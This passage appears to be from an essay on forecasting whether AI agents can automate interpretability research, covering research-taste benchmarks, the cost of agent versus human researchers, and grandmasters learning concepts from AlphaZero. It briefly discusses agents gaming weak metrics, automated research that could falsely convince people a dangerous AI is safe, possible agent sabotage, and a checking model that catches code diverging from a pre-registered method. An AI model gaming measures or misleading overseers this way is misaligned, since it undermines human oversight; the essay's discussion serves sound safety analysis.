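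Other studies also found that agents do well when success is measurable. Wen, Qiu and colleagues found in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that agents beat human researchers at training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had models design experiments for eight AI research problems while a separate agent wrote the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used experimental computation about 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts, although the margin of error is 1.15 to 4.37.

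Sherburn estimates that the best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores have doubled only about every 15 months. A forecaster extrapolating from this experiment could get very different dates for automated research depending on which measure they used.

### Judging which research is worth doing

Choosing a good research question is harder to score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Ten researchers scored proposals written by a model, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher was confident and had scored the two at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

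They estimated that other experts would agree with these choices 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and none of the others did clearly better than guessing.

With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Fable 5 also scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, so it must have got most of the other 18 wrong. It seems to have given too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to focus on that. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with humans.

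The experts also found the task difficult, agreeing with one another only 53% of the time before the discussions and filtering. The test measures agreement with experts, not whether the research would have succeeded, so a model with better judgment than the experts could get a low score.

Agents should speed up interpretability most where a score is hard to improve without real understanding. ARC's challenge to explain its small networks is a good candidate. Chen and colleagues' agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the human researchers. Excluding the cost of running experiments, $40,000 would buy about 10,000 hours of an agent's time but only about 270 hours of a person's. If agents spent 10,000 hours on ARC's 432-parameter network and still failed, that would be much stronger evidence for the pessimists than the human failures so far.

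Agents are more likely to mislead people if they optimize for a poor measure. Partly random autoencoders did almost as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests, so an agent might improve those scores without explaining anything new.

### Checking an explanation and grasping it

AI agents may make explanations easier to find without making them shorter. If they wrote one ten-word sentence about every parameter in a 70-billion-parameter model, someone who read 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 23,000 years to finish. Better explanations would each cover many parameters, but people would probably still need an AI assistant to consult them.

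People can check an explanation without understanding it. Suppose an agent writes a 40,000-page report on the mail company's spam filter. An engineer picks 100 of its claims at random, tests each by ablation and finds that 97 pass. She has good evidence that most of the report is right, but she still can't predict what the filter will do with a new kind of invoice unless she asks the agent.

This would achieve (c), understanding that is good enough for particular uses. It could also count towards (b) if the forecasting question allows AI assistants, but it would not achieve (a). Forecasters who expect AI to do most of the work should therefore say whether the person has to answer without help.

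Checking may also fail. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerous AI is safe, even if the agents don't deliberately sabotage it. In the spam-filter example, the most important claim might be among the three that failed, and random checks would probably miss a single important error among thousands of claims.

Chen and colleagues tried to make their agents' work easier to check. Before seeing any results, each agent had to write a short paper explaining its method and the reasons for it. A separate AI model rejected the method if the code differed materially from the paper. A person can read the paper to understand what an agent tried, but it can't establish why the method worked, because the agent writes it before the experiment.

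### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tested whether people could grasp ideas that researchers had extracted from a network. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. The researchers looked for new ideas as follows:

1. They took a chess position and compared the moves AlphaZero planned to play with worse continuations that its search had considered.
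2. They looked for a direction *v* in the network's activity, with few nonzero entries, that satisfied *v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ at each step *t*. Here *z*ₜ⁺ and *z*ₜ⁻ are the activations for the preferred and worse continuations. Such a direction might represent an idea behind the plan. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.
3. They kept directions that contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games.
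4. They also required the idea to be teachable. Another AI system had to improve faster at positions that used the idea after seeing examples of it.

They then showed chess positions that used these ideas to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. The players tried to find the best moves, then studied AlphaZero's choices, and all four did better when tested again.

In one position, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack a weakened king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back and regroups its pieces on the other side of the board. This gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues say such ideas are difficult to label without oversimplifying them, so the players had to learn from examples rather than definitions.

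The study is better evidence than Schwartz's comparison with cats and calculus about whether people can learn a machine's concepts. It is also a partial answer to Filan, who wrote in the review of Hubinger's post that, as far as Filan knew, nobody had learned anything new about Go from the internals of Go programs. A forecaster who expected superhuman networks to be unreadable mainly because their concepts are too strange should become more optimistic.

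But the study doesn't show what share of AlphaZero's ideas people could learn, because the researchers kept only the teachable ones. Four players are also too few to separate the effects of teaching and practice. The researchers measured improvement by agreement with AlphaZero's moves, so the players might have learned to expect quiet, surprising moves without fully understanding why those moves work. And an idea that a world champion can learn from a few examples may be beyond most people.

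Researchers could run a similar test on explanations of language models. They would give one group of engineers a random sample of all the explanations an agent had produced, while a second group spent the same time studying the model's answers. Both groups would then predict, without the agent's help, how the model would respond to new inputs and ablations. If the first group did much better, its members would have understood something about how the model works. If it did no better, the explanations might still be correct and useful to other programs, but they would not be evidence that people understood the model.
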